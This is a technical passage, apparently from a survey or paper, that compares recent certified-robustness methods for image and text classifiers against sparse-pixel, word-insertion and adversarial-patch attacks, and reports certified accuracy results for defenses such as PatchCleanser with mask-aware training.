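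The newest verifiers use the same ideas as FDROP. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) exactly describes the smallest convex region that contains every allowed attack. In this region, each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction, and the fractions add up to at most the budget. These fractions correspond to FDROP's fractional deletions, and the region gives the exact worst case for a linear function. The paper reports that an earlier, looser method often fails to prove robustness to even one changed pixel.

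*FocusBranch* (2026) first bounds the network's output by a linear function. It then finds the worst case of that function by adding up the largest pixel contributions, as FDROP's adversary does. The bound may be too pessimistic because the linear function only approximates the network. If so, the method divides the possible attacks into smaller groups and bounds each group separately.

Certificates for text must also handle inserted words, which shift the position of everything after them. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of a sequence, at a rate that can depend on the input, and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. Its certificates cover changes up to a certain edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions), so they apply to inserted words, which FDROP and FSCALE could not handle.

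Certified accuracy has recently risen sharply for a narrower attack, in which all the altered pixels lie in one patch, like a sticker on a road sign. A patch has few enough possible positions that a defense can mask each in turn. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested one such defense, PatchCleanser, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of test images with one network and 4.8% with another, because normally trained networks misclassified the masked images. Training the same networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively.
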